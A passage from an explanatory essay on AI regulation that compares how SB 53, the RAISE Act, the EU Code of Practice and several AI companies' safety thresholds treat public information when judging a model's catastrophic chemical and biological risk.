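A company also takes a legal risk if it calls information public without checking. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that had searched for a matching source and recorded the search would be much safer than one that had assumed a source existed.

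New York is better placed than California to clarify the wording. Its new oversight office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act, and could use them to define "publicly accessible" or to require evidence of a search. California's Department of Technology must review several of SB 53's definitions every year, but "catastrophic risk" is not one of them.

The states may also get help checking companies' claims. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help New York's office review safety frameworks, and that Illinois requires independent audits of developers' compliance. An auditor with access to the confidential assessments could compare the answer with the supposed source.

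### Why exempt public information at all?

There is a good reason for the exemption, although SB 53 does not state it. Search engines link to chemistry textbooks, and libraries lend them without being expected to file risk assessments. A model that repeats a sentence from a textbook does much the same thing. Without an exemption, a cautious developer might treat ordinary science as a hazard and stop its model from explaining it to students. An exemption also keeps a company from being blamed for an attack in which its model made no difference.

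However, the definition already deals with that last case, because a risk is catastrophic only if the model would "materially contribute" to the harm. A model hardly does so if the attacker could just as easily have read the same words on a website. The exemption therefore matters mainly when a model contributed materially by giving public information, as with the mill's owner, who could not have assembled the instructions herself.

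The exemption's defenders can answer that it provides valuable certainty, because a developer can check whether a matching source exists much more easily than it can estimate how much a model would help some future attacker. This is true for the question about the number of teeth, but not for the instructions for making the gear, because the developer has to judge how similar a source must be to count as a match. That judgment could involve as much uncertainty as estimating how much the model helps.

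### The European approach

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code is voluntary. Signatories must always assess CBRN risks for models powerful enough to fall under the Code's safety chapter.

The Code treats CBRN risk largely as a matter of lowering barriers for people who want to cause harm. The Commission similarly referred to "lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons" in a statement quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Under this approach, a model can create a risk using only public facts if it makes them much easier to find or use, as in the mill owner's second answer.

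Developers that follow the Code still gather evidence beyond tests of the model itself, using methods such as web searches, literature reviews and studies of what other models on the market can do. This evidence could help establish how high the barrier already is. But the Code does not set a standard person, search time or year for the comparison, so two developers could study the same model and reach different conclusions. One might compare it with a search engine and find a large effect, while the other might compare it with rival chatbots and find almost none. SB 53's exemption rules out the second comparison, at least as proof that information is public.

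The Code also suggests, but does not require, reviewing training data as one way to gather information about a risk, for example by looking for signs of tampering, and filtering the data as one of several safeguards. Developers that sign the Code also accept that a good safeguard should reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". A filter that removed most of virology would be hard to reconcile with that aim, even if every document it removed were dual-use.

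### Company thresholds

SB 53 requires large developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so each company chooses what to compare its model with. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares companies' safety practices, listed the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were using in late 2025. The three companies set their main thresholds for CBRN or biological and chemical weapons differently.

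OpenAI had the most explicit baseline. Its threshold for "high" biological and chemical capability was whether a model gave novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Because 2021 was before ChatGPT, better chatbots could not gradually raise the baseline and make each new model look harmless. The baseline includes the public web of 2021, but only as far as a novice could have used it. If the mill's owner could never have found the German page, that page would not reduce the amount of help attributed to the model.

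Anthropic's 2025 policy, which it has since replaced, defined its threshold mainly in terms of the user. A model met the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. A model met Google DeepMind's threshold if it gave people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional severe harm. "Help" and "uplift" both imply a comparison, but unlike OpenAI, neither company wrote a dated baseline into the threshold itself.

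None of these three thresholds exempted an answer just because its facts were public, so they were stricter on this point than the state laws. The thresholds are also harder to apply, because a company has to estimate uplift, which even the eight-week laboratory trial could not measure precisely.

A company's stricter threshold may also become legally binding. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it fails to follow its own framework. A developer that promises to count help with public facts might therefore have to keep that promise, even though SB 53 alone does not require it. The developer could argue that the law defines a framework as a plan for managing catastrophic risks, so a promise about exempt information is not legally part of the framework. It could also change the threshold, as long as it published the new version and the reasons for the change within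 30 days.
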